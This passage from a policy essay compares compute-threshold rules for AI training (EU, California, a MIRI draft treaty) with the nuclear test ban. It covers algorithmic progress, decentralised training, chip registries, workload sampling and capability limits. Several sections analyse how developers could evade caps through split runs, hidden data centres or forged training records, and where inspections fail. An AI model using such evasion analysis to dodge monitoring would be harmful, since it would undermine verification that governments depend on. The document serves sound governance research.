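| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Law | Duty to publish information and report incidents |
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10²² FLOP | Proposal | Ban unless inspectors approve |
| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposal | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses judged safe |

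The limit on groups of chips supports the limit on training by making large unmonitored runs very slow. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, assuming the chips run at full capacity. At 40 per cent use, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

Many developers have already used more computation than the draft's upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but developers cannot reliably predict those before training.

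### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what previously took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and after a little more than four years what previously took 10²⁶. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year.

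Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could weaken a threshold with little warning.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same pace. If 16 H100s were the right limit at the start, the equivalent limit after three years would be less than one H100. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods. The agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse unless the United States and China approved it within thirty days.

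Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU and California use thresholds mainly to identify the most advanced models, so they might raise them as leading developers use more computation. MIRI wants to keep models below a dangerous level of ability, so it would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

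### Distillation and further training

Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain abilities that would have taken much more computation to develop from scratch.

When a new model learns from a stronger one, the European Commission does not require the developer to count the computation used to train the stronger model. It does ask the developer to count the computation used to generate private training examples, including examples later discarded. Leaving out the stronger model's training avoids counting the same computation again for every model that learns from it, but the total then understates the computation that contributed to the new model's abilities. If a developer instead merges existing models by combining their weights, the computation that produced those weights counts towards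 the total.

Further training of an existing model raises a similar problem, and the three sets of rules handle it differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose another company trained it further with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the original amount:

- In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. This company would not.
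- California adds later training to the original total. The result, 5.5 × 10²⁴, is far below the state's threshold of 10²⁶.
- The MIRI draft would ban the run, because it limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set this separate limit because governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. They think governments could still prevent large modifications.

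### Computation when a model is used

A model can often solve harder problems if it does more computation before answering. OpenAI's o-series models, which write out long chains of reasoning, made this approach prominent from 2024. A developer can therefore improve a model's results without another training run. None of the thresholds in the two laws or the MIRI draft limits the computation used to run a finished model. Scher and colleagues recognise this gap and say that controls on using models would be more invasive, so governments need to stop training before anyone creates a model that is dangerous to run.

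Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from use, because the model must produce many attempted answers before the developer can update its weights. For INTELLECT-2, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, the computers producing answers did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. A rule that counted only the updates would include about a fifth of the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all computation that improved the model when they check whether it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. For the lower threshold that applies to general-purpose models, they should count only computation that directly contributes to updates.

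### Training across separate sites

Distributed training spreads the chips over several places and uses the same total FLOP or more. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training in which a company links several of its own data centres from decentralised training, in which many independent contributors pool their chips over the internet without central control.

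Large companies already train across several data centres, mainly because it is hard to supply several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the companies have not said how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Spreading a run this way would not make it easy to hide, because each site would still need nearly a gigawatt.

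Pooling smaller groups of chips over the internet could make a training run less conspicuous, but slow connections are a serious obstacle. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and exchanges its adjustments with the other sites after every batch. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second. At that rate, the run's 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

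Researchers have greatly reduced this burden. In DiLoCo, a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each site makes up to 500 updates on its own before exchanging the combined result. That cuts communication by up to 500 times with only a small loss of performance. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, the 5,000 years would fall to about ten, and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would reduce that to a little over a year. Other methods send only the most important adjustments, or keep training while the data travel.

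Despite these savings, a model learns less from the same amount of computation as more sites work separately. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. If that trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested the methods together at that scale, so the real loss could be quite different.

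### What decentralised projects have trained

By the end of 2025 several start-ups had trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. Epoch AI's survey from that December covers the main projects:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | What the project did |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | Pre-training on chips on different continents |
| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 billion | Pre-training with the model itself split between computers |
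| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | Pre-training over the internet |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning with more than 800 computers or groups of chips |
| Covenant 72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | Pre-training, still under way in December 2025 |

Such a run can need very little communication. In INTELLECT-1, the contributors' chips worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. The project used 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's threshold for approval but well below the level it would ban. The largest of the completed pre-training runs used about ten times as much.

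Kryś and colleagues report that early models trained this way did worse on standard tests than ordinary models with similar numbers of parameters. But INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a similar amount of computation, so its weak results for its size do not show that decentralised training wasted most of its computation. Its developers may have trained a large model for too short a time.

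Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better than pre-training does, because contributors can produce answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model and so communicate less often. The evidence that decentralised reinforcement learning works well is mixed. INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse in later tests than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues say the decentralised method may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

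*DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for training larger models, with more than 100 billion parameters, over slow connections. Work on the DiLoCo family continued in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Companies have their own reasons to support this research because, according to Epoch AI, the methods can help them reuse older chips and keep a run going when equipment fails.

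### How close decentralised training is to the thresholds

By the end of 2025, decentralised projects had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models. But a project does not need to match the leading companies to cross a low threshold. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly equal to 2,300 H100s at 40 per cent use. At that rate it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, 10²⁵ in about four months and 10²⁶ in three and a half years.

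Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, the decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the projects would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

Past projects give a rough idea of what is possible. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that could train AI at that speed for 100 days would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work, so the same computers would probably achieve less. Epoch AI also considers the roughly 30 billion dollars invested in Bitcoin's computers. The same sum spent on AI chips could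 support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its contributors, and AI projects would need a comparable incentive.

Researchers disagree about how much this threatens compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that advanced training takes place in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that such runs could become hard to detect within a decade. It also cites Mueller, a more radical critic, who argues that controlling AI computation would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Kryś and colleagues respond to the broader worry by arguing that new methods change where the chips can be, but do not reduce the number needed. Large companies can also adopt any improvement and apply it to far more chips.

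That reply is strongest for a threshold near the frontier, such as California's. It is weaker for the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a network the size of Templar could reach in two weeks.

The EU, California and MIRI all count the total compute used for a model, so splitting a run between sites does not legally exempt it from any of these rules. MIRI's draft agreement also treats chips networked to work together as a single group, wherever they are. But a cloud company that hosts one part of a run may not see the rest. Kryś and colleagues call deliberate splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

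## How a cap on training runs compares with the test ban

A cap on AI training would share the test ban's main weakness, because outsiders would struggle to detect small or scattered violations. But inspectors could catch a training run in progress, and governments could track the chips it needs. However, a small forbidden run could benefit a violator far more than a tiny nuclear test would, and the cap would need regular revision.

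### A chain reaction and a round number

The test ban's line is a physical threshold, k = 1, at which a chain reaction sustains itself instead of dying out. That threshold is the same in every country and every year. Nothing comparable happens at 10²⁴ training operations. A model trained with slightly more than that is almost the same as one trained with slightly less, so any training cap is a number that somebody chose, like the 150-kiloton limit on American and Soviet tests.

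*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which would ban training above a set size. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the other two, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The nuclear powers disagreed even more widely about their limit in 1994, and they ended the argument by agreeing on zero. AI negotiators could do the same only by banning all training, including that of small models with harmless uses.

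A cap on training runs would be set above zero, so it could tolerate some error, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did. A developer would gain little by exceeding the cap by a fifth, so inspectors would need only a rough count of the operations, which they could get from chips and records. The zero-yield ban sets a more exact limit, but no distant instrument can show whether a very small experiment stayed within it.

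The training cap would also have to fall as algorithms improved, a problem the test ban's negotiators did not face because their limit was zero.

### What a violation leaves behind

A nuclear test is over in an instant, and if no station records the tremor, the debris is the only evidence left. A large training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors could arrive in the middle of a forbidden one, whereas they could witness a nuclear test only if the host invited them. Throughout the run, the chips draw power and give off heat, and staff have to keep them working. Someone must also buy the chips beforehand, and the finished model, logs and messages remain afterwards.

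But none of this evidence crosses borders by itself the way a seismic wave does. A satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, but it can't show what the chips are computing. The building looks much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, just as a tunnel at Novaya Zemlya looks the same during permitted and forbidden experiments. Computer records are also easier to destroy than nuclear debris. A developer can delete a training log in seconds, while most of the caesium from a nuclear test in 2020 would still be in the rock today.

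### What a small violation is worth

The National Academies found that experienced nuclear states could gain only modestly from tests small enough to hide, which limits the harm from secret testing. A training cap lacks this protection because runs below the cap can already produce useful models, and better algorithms and distillation make those models more capable each year.

Developers can also use small runs to improve the algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations in total. That is a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval. A country could therefore keep to the cap while doing research that makes it obsolete. Scher,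 who also worked on the MIRI draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Some improvements take much more computing power to develop. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. Developers need larger runs to find out which ideas are worth keeping, and larger runs are easier to detect. A company that has already trained very large models may also learn more from small runs than a newcomer would, as the Soviet Union probably learned more from tiny explosions than an inexperienced state could. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that inspectors should watch the leading companies most closely.

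### Checking chips that governments know about

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. The scheme covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it might not detect small runs.

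Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips were being used as their owners said, and that nobody was using undeclared chips. A cheater would choose whichever deception was easier, so even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to operate.

To check declared training runs, Baker and colleagues draw on a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer keeps the training data, the code and intermediate results. Inspectors choose segments at random, rerun them on chips they trust, and check whether the results approximately match the developer's record.

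The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If inspectors repeat 30 segments of a training run, their chance of catching at least one false segment is 96 per cent when a tenth of the record is false, but only 26 per cent when a hundredth is. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A developer might also invent a record for a run that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries.

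An accurate record of one training run does not rule out other work on the same chips. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. If this comparison were accurate to within 5 per cent at a site with 10,000 H100s, it could miss the work of 500 chips. Those chips could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months but would need 160 years to reach 10²⁷, so the error would hardly matter under the highest proposed caps.

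*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another kind of workload record, based on the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but the method does not cover undeclared chips.

The chips could also produce evidence. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved basic software, and that software could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the most direct view of the computation. But security features in chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in such features from Intel and its rival AMD. If a flaw were built into the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips, which would cost 120 billion dollars for four million H100s at 30,000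 dollars each. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner because they need no new technology.

### Finding chips that nobody has declared

A registry of chips would have an advantage over the test ban because anyone planning a large training run has to obtain advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The nuclear powers already own far more plutonium than a small test needs. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the fast memory they need. Governments could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could try to halt its production.

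Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI did not look for smaller sites, so a government search should find more.

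Satellites are mainly useful for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that examined satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip figure comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to conceal a site might succeed with more than 10,000 chips, though it would struggle with 100,000.

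Developers might also evade a cap by splitting up a training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using groups of chips that are each too small to require registration. The simulations extrapolate well beyond any split run carried out so far. But a split run needs more chips in total and more people to install and maintain them, and each extra purchase or employee is another chance of exposure.

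Rahman therefore recommends combining a chip registry with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and limits on both the memory and the computing capacity of unregistered groups of chips. Rahman expects a registry that could verify locations to be highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against governments. Whistleblower programmes are rated just as effective against private developers but weak against governments, because another country's programme cannot easily reach people inside a state project.

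One way to verify a chip's location resembles how seismologists locate a tremor. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Current chips lack this feature, and engineers could add it only to those with suitable built-in software.

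| Check | What it could show | Main gap for small or scattered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Older chips may be missing from it |
| Limit on unregistered clusters | Whether a group of chips found outside the system is lawful | Several groups below the limit could work together |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Inspectors must know where to look |
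| Workload records | Whether a declared run took place as described | No coverage of hidden chips; small discrepancies may escape sampling |
| Chip-level mechanisms | Where a chip is or what it computed | Most existing chips lack them, and someone may break the security |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and its purpose | A small project has fewer people who might report it |

Inspecting a single site could expose a whole training run spread across many sites, because the site has to exchange data with the others. Inspectors might learn where to start from a whistleblower's report. Without an inspection, the report could leave other countries in the same position as with Novaya Zemlya, where one government says it has reliable information and nobody else can check it.

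### How long a fixed cap could last

Chip production is concentrated, which makes it hard to cheat on a very large scale, but training requirements are falling, so a cheater will need fewer chips each year. The level of the cap determines which of these matters more at first. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but very little to enforce one of 10²⁴.

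That advantage would not last. If algorithms keep improving at the present rate, in a little over four years the same hidden site could train in one month a model that would need 10²⁷ FLOP today. Faster chips would make this happen sooner.

A ban on research into better algorithms might delay their discovery. Scher estimates informally that criminal penalties would cut effort on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, partly because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher calls the figure speculative. In future, however, AI systems will probably do much of this research, and copies of a program are harder to find than a team of scientists.

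Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the cap falls, the search for hidden sites will fail first, while checks on new chips and declared data centres will remain workable. Baker and colleagues think no fixed limit on computation is likely to hold indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most capable models, so that governments could prepare defences before many other developers had models with the same abilities.

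A high cap, backed by a registry of new chips, could probably be enforced for several years. A cap as low as the MIRI draft's would depend from the start on finding small sites, which would require informants and intelligence agencies.

### Limits on what models can do

Governments or companies could instead limit a model's measured ability, however much computation went into it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for this purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and a lower figure is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

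OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 to e^0.76 ≈ 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposes that companies agree on a level of loss and not go below it until they have met a specific milestone in monitoring how AI systems behave. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, argues more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

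Such a limit would remain effective as algorithms improved, because it applies to the model and not to the computation used to train it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computation for this reason. The limit would also apply equally to models trained at one site or at a hundred. But inspectors cannot measure a model without access to it, so they would still have to find any secret ones.

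Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning done after pre-training. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, nearly the same loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's index of capability, they score 127 and 142.5. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

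The companies' figures can't yet be compared because each company tests its models on its own private code. American analysts had a similar problem with Soviet tests until the two governments measured explosions together. Similarly, an outside body could test every company's models on the same secret text, though the companies would have to trust it with access. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the companies.

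A measure of ability could work alongside a cap on computation. The EU already does something similar, letting developers contest the presumption its threshold creates. Using both measures is better than relying on either alone, provided the test of ability covers everything the developer did after pre-training.

### Lessons for drafting an AI agreement

Because the test ban's negotiators left "explosion" undefined, governments have been able to argue for thirty years about whether a hydronuclear experiment is one. An AI agreement would plausibly face the same trouble, since existing rules already differ on which computation counts towards a training run. The agreement should specify how to count reinforcement learning, further training of an existing model, data generated by other models, and work spread over several sites, and it should list what remains allowed.

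When India tried to define a nuclear explosion, its proposed text also seemed to forbid laser fusion. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar difficulty in drafting a limit on the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather restrict some harmless work than let important work escape the limit. That suits a limit on a company's total effort, but a government facing criminal penalties or sanctions would want a more exact rule. Negotiators would also need a procedure for updating the definition, because AI methods change much faster than nuclear physics.

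In the nuclear case, inspections have also been harder to arrange once governments have accused one another. Russia has refused to admit inspectors before the test ban treaty enters into force, and China has reportedly declined nearby seismic stations. The American and Soviet visits of 1988 are a partial exception, because they took place four years after President Reagan accused Moscow of a likely violation. The conclusion that AI inspectors should be in place before the first accusation is therefore an inference from a mixed record. An AI agreement could help by letting inspections begin between the first countries to join, whereas any one of nine states can delay inspections under the test ban treaty.

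A legal right to inspect may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no government has ever used this power. Asking for such an inspection amounts to an accusation. Routine visits avoid that problem, and they have a domestic precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Permanent inspectors at the largest data centres would probably be easier to accept than a special visit after an accusation.

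An innocent country also needs a way to clear itself. Seismic recordings cleared Russia after the Kara Sea tremor of 1997, but nothing comparable exists for hydronuclear experiments. AI developers could keep sealed records of their runs, which inspectors could test if a dispute arose. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would control the machines to make sure the tests were honest, while the developer would protect its secrets by controlling what left the building, which would be only a short result such as pass or fail. No one knows yet whether this would satisfy rival governments, because engineers have not built such a system at scale and tried to attack it. The results would also apply only to the chips the system covered, so a country accused of running a hidden data centre would need the registry and inspections as well.

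Some findings would remain ambiguous, as the tremor near Lop Nur has. Baker and colleagues list steps a verifier could take in such cases, from asking for an explanation and investigating specific concerns to requesting a temporary shutdown of the chips and imposing partial penalties. They also suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. If the test ban treaty had required seismic stations close to each test site from the day a state signed it, other governments could object to missing stations in China without having to guess whether it declined them out of guilt or habit, or claiming to know what had happened underground. Applying this to AI is again an inference, but it would be simple to draft a rule that a state breaches the agreement if it turns inspectors away from a registered data centre, regardless of what the chips there had been computing.
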